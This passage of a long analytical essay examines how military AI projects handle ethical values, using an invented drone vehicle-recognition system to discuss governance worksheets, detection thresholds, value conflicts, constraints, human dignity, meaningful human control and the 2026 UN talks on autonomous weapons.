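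- name the ethical or legal frameworks it will use
- employ subject experts
- verify and validate the system.

The second tool is a risk matrix. For each activity, the team records the ethical topic, the risk, the planned actions, a timeline, the expected outcome, the person responsible and the current status. In the vehicle finder project, one row might cover tests of whether the software marks civilian cars as military, with a named engineer and a deadline. Unlike a principle alone, this gives somebody a definite task. But risk in the matrix means risk "to the project objectives", so a team could rate a danger to civilians as low because it would not delay the project, unless protecting civilians is one of the objectives.

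The third tool, a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for projects above a certain level of ethical risk. The contractor writes it to show how its software will meet the government's legal and ethical requirements, and officials can use it in the Article 36 weapons review. Devitt and colleagues presented all three tools as still under internal review. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) noted that Australia had not yet adopted a framework specifically for AI in defence. The department's 2026 policy now provides one.

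In November 2021, the US Defense Innovation Unit, which buys prototypes from commercial technology companies, published worksheets for vendors and officials to complete at the planning, development and deployment stages. The questions cover topics such as possible harms, suitable metrics and plans for dealing with errors. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the guidelines were "highly prescriptive and rooted in action" (*Defense Department proposes new guidelines for developing AI technologies*, 2021), although they don't prescribe answers to the questions.

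Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022, and the Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* describes the results. Each sheet took roughly two to six hours, and the time varied widely with risk. Some vendors gave such short answers that officials could not judge whether the project complied. One vendor hesitated to explain how it checked for unintended bias because it feared revealing commercial secrets. Officials resolved this by promising confidentiality and asking the vendor to describe its metrics instead of sharing its source code. After deployment, the department often lacked the staff and tools to monitor systems, and its customers rarely set aside money for monitoring.

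The department later built a larger Responsible AI Toolkit on these worksheets and on IEEE 7000, among other sources. The Department of Defense's *RAI Toolkit* explains that users translate operational requirements into functional ones and then into technical specifications. They also write "Statements of Concern", which can be as short as a sentence or two, and estimate the impact and likelihood of each. A team might be concerned that the vehicle finder will mistake farm trucks for military ones at dusk. The team proposes a remedy and tracks the concern for as long as the system exists.

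### Undefined words and secret projects

Many of the questions in these tools contain terms that a designer needs help with. The Department of Defense's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes the question "Do the advantages outweigh the disadvantages, known or possible?" It does not specify whose advantages count or how much worse a disadvantage must be. The IEEE criterion of avoiding "unnecessary harm" has the same gap. The Department of Defense's *Responsibility Flows Questionnaire* has an entry for who is responsible for evaluating trade-offs, but each project must fill in the name.

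Supporters can reply that no general form could define these terms for both a payroll program and a missile, and that an open question makes people discuss what a fixed answer would hide. The Defense Innovation Unit takes this view and considers its process successful if a team has identified and documented the issues, even if it has not resolved them. This is a good defence of the questions at the planning stage, but a weaker one when an official has to approve the system, because documenting a danger does not remove it. By then the team needs to have replaced the general words with thresholds, such as the maximum share of civilian cars that the vehicle finder may wrongly mark.

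Secrecy is harder to overcome. Value sensitive design and IEEE 7000 both depend on consulting the people a system affects, and Boshuijzen-van Burken identifies the classified nature of weapons design as a threat to the method. A ministry can hardly show a new targeting system to the public, let alone to civilians in a country where it may one day fight. The Gepard study drew only on officers, although it counts civilians and opposing governments among those with interests at stake in combat.

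Teams can partly work around secrecy by separating the classified details from the moral question. The vehicle finder's sensors and exact error rates may be classified, but people can discuss how many false alarms are acceptable without knowing either. Boshuijzen-van Burken lists public debate as one of the method's opportunities. Teams can also recruit experts with security clearance to speak for absent groups, or write value scenarios from the point of view of a driver in the footage. These substitutes are better than nothing, but people the ministry has chosen and cleared may not object to the same things as the driver would.

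### Whether ethical guidance changes what developers do

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the simplest form of guidance, a written code, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The ACM, a professional association for computing, intends its code to serve as a basis for ethical decisions. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the ACM code was the backbone, and saw a short version of it with a link to the full text.

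All the participants then responded to 11 short cases, most of which came from real dilemmas that developers had discussed online. For each case they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The groups' answers showed no statistically significant difference on any case, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers excluded students who had barely looked at the background material.

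The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The comparison group had also received a reminder about ethics, so the study tested only what the code added to that reminder. The samples were also small. In one case about intellectual property, 35 of the 49 professionals with the code chose the first action, compared with 28 of the 56 without it. With 11 cases tested, a gap that size could easily be chance, but a larger study might confirm it. The study also recorded only what participants said they would do. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions among people who had a code.

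In one study, 63 students considered a case resembling the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated pollution tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing to write such software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that knowing about the scandal changed their answers. But it suggests that military developers might learn more from a detailed account of a past targeting error than from another list of principles.

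Later methods require developers to do more than read. Spiekermann and Winkler report that, across three case studies, value-based engineering uncovered ten times as many potential harms to values as ordinary development. But Spiekermann co-authored both the studies and the standard, and a longer list of harms does not by itself make a product safer. In the 2022 trials of the American worksheets, vendors with a firm grasp of responsible AI also tended to perform better overall, but competent companies may simply be good at both. To decide whether to require such methods, a ministry would need a comparison of finished systems from teams that used them and teams that did not, which neither the case studies nor the trials provide.

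## What a conflict between design values is, and where it gets settled

A team that has turned its values into design requirements may find that no single design serves all of them best. In a *value conflict*, the team has at least two designs to choose from, the best design by one value alone differs from the best by another, and neither value has absolute priority. If a ministry held that the smallest gain in civilian safety outweighed any gain in speed, the team could rank its designs by civilian safety and use speed only to break ties. The philosopher James Griffin called this kind of priority "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

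A conflict between values is different from a disagreement between people. In *Design for values*, Van de Poel (2024) gives the example of a lighter car, which uses less energy but is harder to fit with safety features such as airbags. A designer working alone would still face this choice. Colleagues can disagree about whether a value is relevant, how important it is, what it means or what it requires of a particular design. Two officers may both want the vehicle finder to be transparent, but one wants a reason for every flag and the other wants a record of the training data. If the team can provide both, the disagreement ends without a trade-off.

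### Engineering, money and the conflicts that remain

Some conflicts between values depend on which designs people know about, and better engineering can remove or reduce them. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to dam an estuary called the Eastern Scheldt. The dam would have protected people but ruined a tidal habitat and its fisheries. Raising the dikes instead would have spared the habitat, but probably with less protection for people. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close in a storm, and the Dutch eventually built one.

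Other conflicts come from a shortage of money or time. The vehicle finder may need six more weeks of tests in snow and at dusk, while a convoy needs it now. In *Conflicting values*, published by KAN, a German body for workplace safety and standards, the ethicist Jaana Hallamaa explains such cases with the safety scientist Erik Hollnagel's "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off". Time spent preparing for a task is not available for doing it, yet nobody can work efficiently without some preparation. Hallamaa concludes that thoroughness should count for more as the consequences of failure grow. This is sensible advice when the deadline is fixed. But officials who present the delay as a choice between safety and readiness may be hiding a third option, which is to pay for more testers.

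The remaining conflicts persist in every design anyone can build, whatever the budget. Three imagined military cases show how hard it can be to tell which kind of conflict a team faces.

Robustness can conflict with transparency. Suppose a large neural network recognises trucks under patterned nets, while a simpler model with readable rules misses them. Engineers could add a warning that appears whenever an image differs greatly from the network's training data. Operators would then know when to doubt the network, but not why it had flagged a particular truck. That remaining conflict may last for years or end with the next advance in research, because nobody has shown that a robust model must be opaque.

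Explanation can conflict with security. A full explanation of why the software flagged a truck helps an investigator find errors, but it would also help an enemy build a decoy. The team can avoid much of this conflict by giving full logs to investigators with security clearance and a shorter explanation to operators. The conflict remains for outsiders. If a strike kills a driver, the family may want to know what the software mistook for a weapon, but the ministry cannot publish that detail without revealing it to the enemy.

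Requiring human approval can conflict with responding quickly. Suppose a missile will hit a ship 10 seconds after the radar detects it, and an officer needs 15 seconds to check the alarm and approve a response. A clearer screen might save two or three seconds, which is not enough. A radar that gave 40 seconds' warning would remove the conflict, so the navy may have to decide whether to pay for one. If no such radar exists, every possible design will have this conflict.

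The type of conflict therefore depends on the available designs as much as on the values. A team can identify it by asking what would have to change for one design to be best for both values. Officials who treat a shortage of money as a moral dilemma give up a value they could have kept. Treating a lasting conflict as a technical problem may leave them waiting for a solution that never comes, while crews use whatever setting the supplier chose.

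### Values with no common unit

The team could measure robustness as the share of camouflaged trucks that a finder detects, and transparency as the share of its errors that investigators can explain. No fact about trucks or errors determines how many percentage points of one are worth a point of the other. In its basic sense, *incommensurability* is this lack of a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word in a stronger sense, for two options of which neither is better and which are not equally good either. The main argument that such options exist, which Joseph Raz illustrated with a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, also works for two vehicle finders:

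1. Neither the robust finder nor the explainable one is better overall.
2. An improved robust finder that detects one more truck in a thousand is better than the original robust finder.
3. The improved finder is still not better overall than the explainable one.
4. If the two original finders were equally good, the improved one would have to be better than the explainable one. They are therefore not equally good.

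Critics offer two other explanations. One finder may in fact be better, but the team doesn't know enough to see it. Or "better" may be a vague word like "bald", with borderline cases that no further facts would settle. The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the argument but holds that the options can still be compared, because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For a ministry, the dispute matters mainly when someone proposes more tests, which might reveal the better finder if the problem is ignorance but will only postpone the choice if it is vagueness or parity.

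When values are incommensurable, the values themselves don't determine how much of one should be traded for another, so somebody must choose the weights in any combined score. Boot goes further in *Compromise Between Incommensurable Ethical Values*, arguing that incommensurability sometimes prevents a principled compromise, meaning a balance that people reach rationally, for instance by assigning relative weights.

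Some choices are still worse than others. A team can reject a finder that is worse in every respect, or one that breaks the law. It can also compare extreme cases. Chang thinks Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, but Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Similarly, a finder that is slightly easier to explain but misses half the trucks is plainly worse than one that finds nearly all of them. The team can then choose among the remaining finders and give its reasons under its own name.

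### A detection threshold is a value choice

Some of these choices look like routine engineering. Recognition software typically scores each object and flags it if the score passes a threshold. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021) says that setting this threshold involves a value judgement. Its recommendations grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress and president.

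In an invented example of this judgement, a drone films 1,000 vehicles, 100 military and 900 civilian. The team can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Military vehicles flagged | Military vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 45 | 1 in 3 |
| B | 70 | 30 | 9 | About 1 in 9 |

Compared with B, setting A detects 20 more military vehicles and wrongly flags 36 more civilian ones, or 1.8 extra false flags for each extra detection. Let *m* be the harm of missing a military vehicle and *f* the harm of flagging a civilian one. The total harm is 10*m* + 45*f* under A and 30*m* + 9*f* under B, so A does less harm if *m* is more than 1.8 times *f*. Anyone who prefers A on these grounds therefore treats a missed military vehicle as at least 1.8 times as bad as a false flag, and anyone who prefers B treats it as at most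 1.8 times as bad. An engineer who chooses A because it "finds more vehicles" makes the same judgement as others who prefer A, but without stating it.

The calculation assumes that all errors of one kind are equally bad and that their harms add up. It also describes only the choice, not the values, so it doesn't prove that a missed target and a frightened family can be measured in the same unit.

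Whether 1.8 is reasonable depends on what happens after a flag. If an analyst takes a second look, a mistaken flag may take up a minute of their time, and A is the obvious choice. If a flag leads quickly to a strike, a mistaken one may kill the people in the car, and even B may be too permissive. So the same software may need a different threshold for each use.

It may also need a different threshold in each place. Suppose the drone moves to a town where only 10 of the 1,000 vehicles are military, and the software is as accurate as before. Setting A now flags 9 military vehicles and about 50 civilian ones, while setting B flags 7 and about 10. Setting A therefore detects two more military vehicles than B but wrongly flags about 40 more civilian ones. That is roughly 20 extra false flags for each extra detection, eleven times as many as before.

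Horvitz and colleagues advise agencies to document such trade-offs and the error rates they accept, to have suitable experts review them, possibly at regular intervals, and to allow for changes in context. They also want limits that exclude certain outcomes. More data and better models can reduce both kinds of error, so the amount a ministry spends on them also reflects its values. The same problem arises outside targeting. Designers of a system that predicts aircraft faults have to balance missed faults against false alarms while trying to limit the number of extra sensors on the aircraft.

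### Ways to resolve a conflict

Van de Poel groups the methods for dealing with conflicting values into four types. *Optimising* means making the values comparable and looking for the best design overall. *Satisficing* means accepting a design that reaches a minimum on every value. *Respecification* means revising what a value requires in the case at hand. *Innovation* means looking for a new design that avoids the conflict, as the Dutch barrier largely did.

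Optimising usually means using weighted scores, and the slides warn that a calculation is not necessarily more objective, since its result can depend on the measurement scale. Ranking the options without scores can also fail to identify a best one. Suppose a team ranks three finders, X, Y and Z, on each value. The order is X, Y, Z for robustness, Y, Z, X for transparency and Z, X, Y for speed. X then beats Y on two values out of three, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so every finder loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining several voters' rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case, and the proof also applies to values in place of voters. A team can still solve a particular case, but no general formula based on rankings alone will always work.

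Satisficing needs less information, because nobody has to compare one value with another. But several designs may meet every minimum, or none may. If none does, the ministry must lower a minimum, look for a new design or decide not to build the system. Some minimums are fixed limits that a ministry should not lower, whatever it would gain.

Respecification can be the most productive method, but it is also the easiest to abuse. In the 1990s, refrigerator makers needed a replacement for coolants that damaged the ozone layer. They had specified safety as using a coolant that does not burn, which excluded propane and isobutane, although these gases do much less harm to the climate than the replacement the industry preferred. A German manufacturer then showed that a refrigerator with a flammable coolant could have a low risk of explosion, and a certification body approved it. The new specification,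 a low risk of explosion, served the same purpose as the old one, which was to keep people from harm.

In the ship's case, a navy could respecify human control as the British ministry does, as setting limits in advance. The crew would then lose the chance to notice that a particular target is an airliner. One way to check a new specification is to ask whether people who care about the value would have accepted it before the conflict arose.

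*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024) compares five approaches that developers can use for civilian or military systems.

| Approach | What the team does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant aspect | Picks one value, perhaps because it is the cheapest to serve, and lets it win | Leaves no room for balance |
| Risk reduction | Gives up some of one value to prevent a particular failure, then adds safeguards to limit the damage | The team may misjudge the risk, and the safeguards may not be enough |
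| Requirements engineering | Maps how each possible model and type of data would help or harm each value | The map can become very complex |
| Quantitative ranking | Gives each design a weighted score | Scores and weights can be subjective |
| Principlism | Tests a proposed trade-off against six conditions | Teams can apply the same conditions and reach different results |

Their example of a map concerns a bank's login system. Replacing an older speech model with a neural network raises accuracy by 5% but makes the system harder to explain. Adding pictures of the customer's face raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. A team that draws this map early can see every conflict at once, before paying for any of the options. It still has to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the loss of privacy.

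Principlism comes from medical ethics and gives more help with that decision. If the navy wanted to let its ship fire without an officer's approval, it would have to show that:

- it has a stronger justification for speed than for approval
- faster firing has a realistic chance of saving the ship
- no morally better alternative exists, such as a longer-range radar
- it is limiting approval as little as possible, for example by switching to automatic fire only when a missile is seconds away
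- it is keeping the bad effects to a minimum, for example by staying clear of airliners' routes
- it is treating everyone affected impartially.

The condition about alternatives is especially useful because it helps designers find conflicts that engineering or money could remove. The condition about impartiality is hard to apply in war because a state owes its own sailors particular care. The conditions also don't specify a moral theory, so a team that tries to do the most good in total may approve a different design from a team that puts the worst-off people first.

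Sanderson and colleagues conclude that no approach suits every organisation or system. They propose that teams look for conflicts at the start of a project, settle each one with one or more of the five approaches, and record their reasons. They compare the approaches by argument rather than by trials, so the comparison shows what each approach requires of a team but not which one leads to better systems. They point out that many developers are unaware of these trade-offs. Without a policy from their organisation, individuals settle them as they arise, according to their own knowledge and preferences.

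### Choices that settle a conflict before anyone names it

Guidance from above can also settle a conflict, sometimes without its writers noticing. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2025) identifies five choices that anyone writing guidance for military AI has to make, each with a trade-off. The threshold example shows how these choices could affect designs. The research, which the UK Ministry of Defence funded, gives good reasons to expect that they do, but it doesn't measure by how much because it reviews general literature on AI governance and does not follow particular defence projects.

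The team may overlook risks if the *lifecycle model* has too few stages, but too many stages make the team apply the principles so often that the guidance becomes unwieldy, and new technology soon makes such a detailed model out of date. Blanchard and colleagues recommend a middle level of detail. They also want allies to use consistent models, because a country that borrows another's system will need assurance about how its makers built it. If the model for the vehicle finder includes no review when the drone moves to a new area, setting A will stay in use in the town, where it produces 20 false flags for each extra detection.

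The choice of *stakeholders* has two parts: whom to involve and how much say to give them. Officials can consult people and then do the ethical analysis themselves, or they can let them take part in reaching the conclusions. A wider group brings in more points of view, but it is harder to involve everyone in a meaningful way, especially in secret projects. Blanchard and colleagues do not recommend one form of involvement for every case. They advise officials to work out:

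- how to classify stakeholders
- how they will take part
- when they will take part, for instance after every major upgrade
- whether the public interest requires limits on participation
- whether participants remain accountable for harm that occurs later.

Soldiers in a convoy may well prefer setting A, and local drivers setting B, so the list of people invited could decide the threshold.

*Accountability* can serve four goals: making people follow rules, having them report and explain their actions, examining the evidence, and imposing consequences. Audits before deployment help align a system with the principles but give less weight to transparency. Assessments published after deployment support transparency and public trust but do less to secure compliance. Blanchard and colleagues recommend choosing the goal before the tool and building on a defence organisation's existing accountability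 structures. For ethical principles, they favour compliance. An audit before deployment could stop a team from using setting A in a town, whereas a later report could only show how many civilian cars the setting had flagged.

*Auditing* requires choosing measures and auditors. Numbers help predict what a system will do, but they leave out the social setting, can hide conflicts between principles and may tempt a team to aim at the number itself. If the audit of the vehicle finder counts only detected military vehicles, setting A scores higher, 90 to 70, and the team can choose it without discussing the civilian cars. Blanchard and colleagues therefore recommend using qualitative measures as well. Internal auditors tend to know more about a system, while external ones are more impartial, and the choice should depend on the risk. An organisation can make its own audits more credible by giving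 independent people seats on its ethics board or by publishing case studies for outside experts to examine. Blanchard and colleagues also call for third-party audits of suppliers and would treat a refusal as a warning sign.

The choice of *transparency and traceability mechanisms* determines who can learn what. Transparency covers the system's data and algorithms, while traceability covers its development, including who made which decision and why. Blanchard and colleagues consider traceability the key to putting principles into practice, and suggest that developers use established, reusable design methods so that others can follow their work. In defence, openness has to be balanced against military necessity and the need to protect sensitive information. They recommend giving each audience information that is truthful, relevant, clear and no longer than necessary. Where a ministry must keep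 details secret, it should disclose the criteria it used to strike the balance. For example, it could keep the vehicle finder's threshold secret but publish who approved it and how many false flags they were prepared to accept for each extra detection.

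## Values treated as limits that may not be traded

Setting a threshold for the vehicle finder means deciding how much of one kind of error to accept in exchange for less of another. Many people think that some values should never be traded in this way. A ministry that agrees can write them into a design standard as *constraints*, limits that a design must respect however much it would gain by crossing them. The main candidates in military AI are legal prohibitions, human dignity and meaningful human control.

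### How a constraint differs from a very large weight

Let V be the military value of a design, in points, and H the harm it is likely to do, such as the number of civilian vehicles it wrongly strikes in 1,000 missions. A ministry can deal with the harm in two ways:

- **Constraint:** choose the design with the highest V among those for which H ≤ L, where L is the limit.
- **Weight:** choose the design with the highest V − wH, where w is the number of points deducted for each wrongful strike.

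Suppose a ministry is choosing an armed drone. It could set a limit of 5 or a weight of 10.

| Design | Value (V) | Wrongful strikes (H) | Within the limit of 5? | Score with a weight of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 1 | Yes | 40 |
| Q | 58 | 4 | Yes | 18 |
| R | 100 | 10 | No | 0 |
| S | 700 | 60 | No | 100 |

If only P, Q and R are on offer, the weight selects P, the safest design. Once a supplier offers S, the same weight selects S, which wrongly strikes 60 times as many vehicles as P. Raising the weight to 15 would rule out S, but a design with the same harm as S and a value of 1,000 would still be selected. A large enough gain can outweigh any harm under any finite weight, whereas the constraint rules out S regardless of its gain.

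The constraint selects Q, which no weight could do, because Q scores higher than R only if the weight is above 7 and higher than P only if it is below about 2.7. An infinite weight would also fail, because it would always select the least harmful design, however small the difference in harm.

The weakness of constraints is that a design gets no credit for staying well below the limit. Q therefore beats P by eight points of value, although it wrongly strikes four times as many vehicles. A ministry can correct this by combining the methods, rejecting every design above the limit and deducting points for harm below it. Umbrello (2021), in *Towards a Value Sensitive Design Framework for Attaining Meaningful Human Control*, similarly separates values that a design should promote from values it should respect. Values to promote fit naturally into a score, and values to respect into limits.

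### What the law forbids and what it tells commanders to weigh

Distinction is a fixed limit, because no military advantage can justify directing an attack at civilians. Proportionality requires weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage, but the result is binding. The duty to take precautions applies even when the expected civilian harm would not be excessive. The law therefore combines fixed limits with weighing, much as the ministry could when choosing its drone.

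Both kinds of rule are harder to apply to a weapon that selects its own targets, as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains. The person who activates it does not know exactly what will trigger a strike, or when and where, and so must make sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is easier if the weapon responds only to a type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to resemble. It is much harder if the targets are utility trucks that soldiers have taken over, because fleeing civilians may drive trucks of the same shape. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack, even if the intended targets are military.

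Designers can turn distinction into limits on the types of target, the area and the running time that software can enforce. Proportionality is harder to program because the value of destroying a target changes with the wider battle, so a figure for military advantage that engineers load before launch could be wrong by the time the weapon fires. Several states, including France and the United Kingdom, say commanders should assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes on several radars in a single operation against an air-defence system, but not for unrelated strikes by the same weapon.

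### Human dignity and machines that kill people

In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). One common reason for drawing the line there is human dignity, the worth that every person has simply by being human. The argument has five premises and two conclusions:

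1. Every person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill that person in war.
2. A killing respects that worth only if someone who understands what it means to take a life has judged it to be justified.
3. A machine has no such understanding. It matches sensor readings to a profile.
4. When an autonomous weapon selects and kills someone, no human has made that judgement about the killing.
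5. The killing therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if the machine made no mistake.
6. Gains elsewhere, including lives saved, cannot justify violating a person's dignity.
7. Nobody should therefore use a machine that selects and kills people.

The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because much ordinary warfare seems to fail it. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider the people in it one by one, and soldiers sometimes kill out of fear or hatred. Defenders of the premise can reply that a commander chose to attack that trench at that moment and could have held back. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench for the next ten minutes has made almost the same choice, so this commander's judgement is probably specific enough if the first one's is.

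The third premise may look weaker as AI improves. A defender can reply that a machine could not be held accountable for a death even if it always predicted what a conscientious officer would decide. Critics can respond that the officer who deployed the machine can be held accountable for the death.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how specific the judgement has to be. A commander who activates the weapon has judged that people who fit a profile may be killed. Defenders object that a profile cannot take account of what a particular person is doing. The ICRC gives the example of a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands, movements that a sensor may be unable to distinguish from those of a soldier preparing to shoot. This objection is strong against a weapon that patrols for a day, but weaker against one that strikes seconds after a person has looked at the target.

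Under the sixth premise, dignity is a constraint. Critics ask why villagers should accept a higher risk of death so that a human, not a machine, makes the decision. Defenders can reply that a constraint limits what an army may do and does not require it to minimise total violations. For example, an army may not torture one prisoner to stop the enemy from torturing two. But torturing the prisoner would make one person suffer for the sake of others. If a machine lowered the risk for every villager, each of them would have a reason to prefer it, and it is harder to see whose dignity the army would protect by refusing to use it.

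The argument therefore supports a narrower limit than the one it proposes. It is a good reason not to let machines select people by profile when those people may surrender, be wounded or turn out to be civilians before the weapon fires. It does not justify stopping a ship's gun from shooting down missiles. Although testers cannot measure dignity, they can check whether a person's presence ever triggers the weapon.

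### Meaningful human control over one drone

Most parties to the debate agree that people should control weapons, but they disagree about what counts as control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines control as meaningful if humans can make all the moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values, and machines make none. A machine may still carry out a decision that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does. A mine that waits for the sound of a certain ship is a less clear case. An uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat comes closer to making the decision itself.

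Van Diggelen and colleagues accept both *prior control*, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, and *real-time control*, which they exercise as it happens. People have more time to think when they exercise control in advance, but better information when they exercise it in real time. The researchers expect that the best design will usually combine the two. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* is stricter, holding that earlier human input cannot replace control during use and that weapons may have to operate at human speed.

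Umbrello's broader definition combines the control that planners and commanders exercise over an operation with the control that designers build into the system. Under this definition, even "full" autonomy need not be a problem. Taddeo and colleagues require that someone who understands the system be able to disconnect it in time. Russia's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

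Suppose a drone circles over a road for an hour, looking for tanks. Each definition would lead to a different design.

| Definition of control | What the drone needs | What it does when it finds a tank |
|---|---|---|
| Control during use | A live video link and a pause before every strike | Waits for an operator's approval |
| Humans make all moral decisions | Limits on target, area and time, set before launch, and a way to refer doubtful cases | Attacks a clear match within the limits and refers anything else to an operator |
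| Control through planning and design | Tested behaviour that follows the commander's plan, and records of who decided what | Attacks if the plan allows it |
| Power to disconnect | A live link and a stop command that works in time | Attacks unless an operator stops it |
| Each state decides | Whatever national policy requires | Follows national policy |

Testers can easily check for a pause or a working stop command. It would be harder to tell whether a drone had made a moral decision, and van Diggelen and colleagues leave that judgement to experts. But a feature that is easy to check can still fail to give anyone control. An operator with four seconds and a blurred picture may approve whatever the software proposes and then take the blame. Van Diggelen and colleagues compare this to an autonomous car that suddenly hands over to its driver in difficult traffic. A useful limit would therefore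 require operators' approval and specify the time and information they must have.

### The Red Cross proposals and the UN talks

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon includes landmines, which need no AI, but excludes software that only supports human decisions. The ICRC's rules would therefore not cover the vehicle finder as long as a person decides on each strike.

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two groups of autonomous weapons:

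- those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain
- those that people design or use to target humans directly.

It would allow other autonomous weapons only under these restrictions:

- Their targets must be military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.
- Their use must have limits on duration, area and scale.
- No civilians or civilian objects may be present.
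- A human must supervise them effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Where this is not possible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

These are constraints because no military gain can excuse a breach. The ICRC argues that they largely match current practice, since forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. It also cites landmines as a precedent. States restricted mines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most agreed to ban those that a person sets off, but not anti-vehicle mines. The ICRC finds blinding laser weapons an even more encouraging precedent, because states banned them before anyone had used them in battle.

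The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. The draft of July 2026 would have banned the use of weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for human judgement and control, and for tests in realistic conditions. But it did not ban targeting people, and it no longer restricted targets to those that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to restore that restriction and to ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons".

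The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The convention's 128 member states then met in Geneva for a review conference, which ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

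The experts have a mandate to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide whether it will be binding until it has been drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The convention is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty before the end of 2028. Until then, writers of design standards have to take their limits from existing law, national policy and any terms that suppliers impose.

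### The case against a ban

States that oppose a ban can argue that the law already forbids the worst weapons, so a new ban would mainly affect weapons that forces could use lawfully. Distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, and the ICRC itself holds that existing law prohibits an autonomous weapon whose user cannot predict its effects. The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require of autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would settle this. Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn that people could interpret a ban on weapons without meaningful human control in several ways, and that it could irresponsibly restrict the forces of countries that accept it.

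The most serious objection is that a ban could cost civilian lives:

1. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians by mistake because they are frightened, tired or rushed.
2. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire until it has better evidence.
3. Some machines will therefore make fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers.
4. A ban would keep those machines out of use and leave the decisions to soldiers.
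5. More civilians would die as a result.

Russia's delegate similarly claimed at the September meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm, but gave no figures. The lack of figures is not a reason to dismiss the claim. If it is true, people who defend a ban have to be able to justify it to the additional people who would die under it.

The third premise needs evidence from conditions like those of war, where an enemy tries to deceive the machine. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous systems are less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Even if the premise is true, it concerns the rate of mistakes, not their number. Suppose 4% of soldiers' strikes hit civilians by mistake, compared with 2% of a machine's. If the machine is so cheap and fast that commanders order 300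 strikes instead of 100, mistaken strikes rise from four to six.

The fourth premise leaves out a third option. Under a ban on autonomous attacks, soldiers could still use the same recognition software and approve each strike themselves. If soldiers alone make mistakes in 4% of strikes, the machine alone in 2% and the two together in 1%, the ban saves lives. It would lead to more deaths if operators made the machine's results worse, perhaps by overruling it when they panic. Opponents of a ban therefore need to compare the machine alone with a soldier using the machine, not with an unaided soldier. Their argument is stronger where nobody has time to approve a strike, but many of those cases involve incoming missiles, which the ICRC's proposals would still let machines attack.

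New evidence could justify changing a limit, but the revised limit still may not be traded against other values. The officials who write a standard can revise it after trials, but a project team that wants a faster drone still has to obey it.

### Conflicting limits, uncertain limits and a lost link

**Two limits can conflict when one of them requires action.** If they only forbid actions, a system may be able to obey both by doing nothing. But suppose a standard says that an armed drone must destroy itself if nobody can control it, and that it must never explode near civilians. If the drone loses contact above a town, it cannot obey both rules. A designer could avoid the conflict by having the drone make its warhead harmless instead of blowing it up, or by keeping the drone away from towns. If neither is possible, the standard has to specify which rule prevails, and the other is no longer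 absolute.

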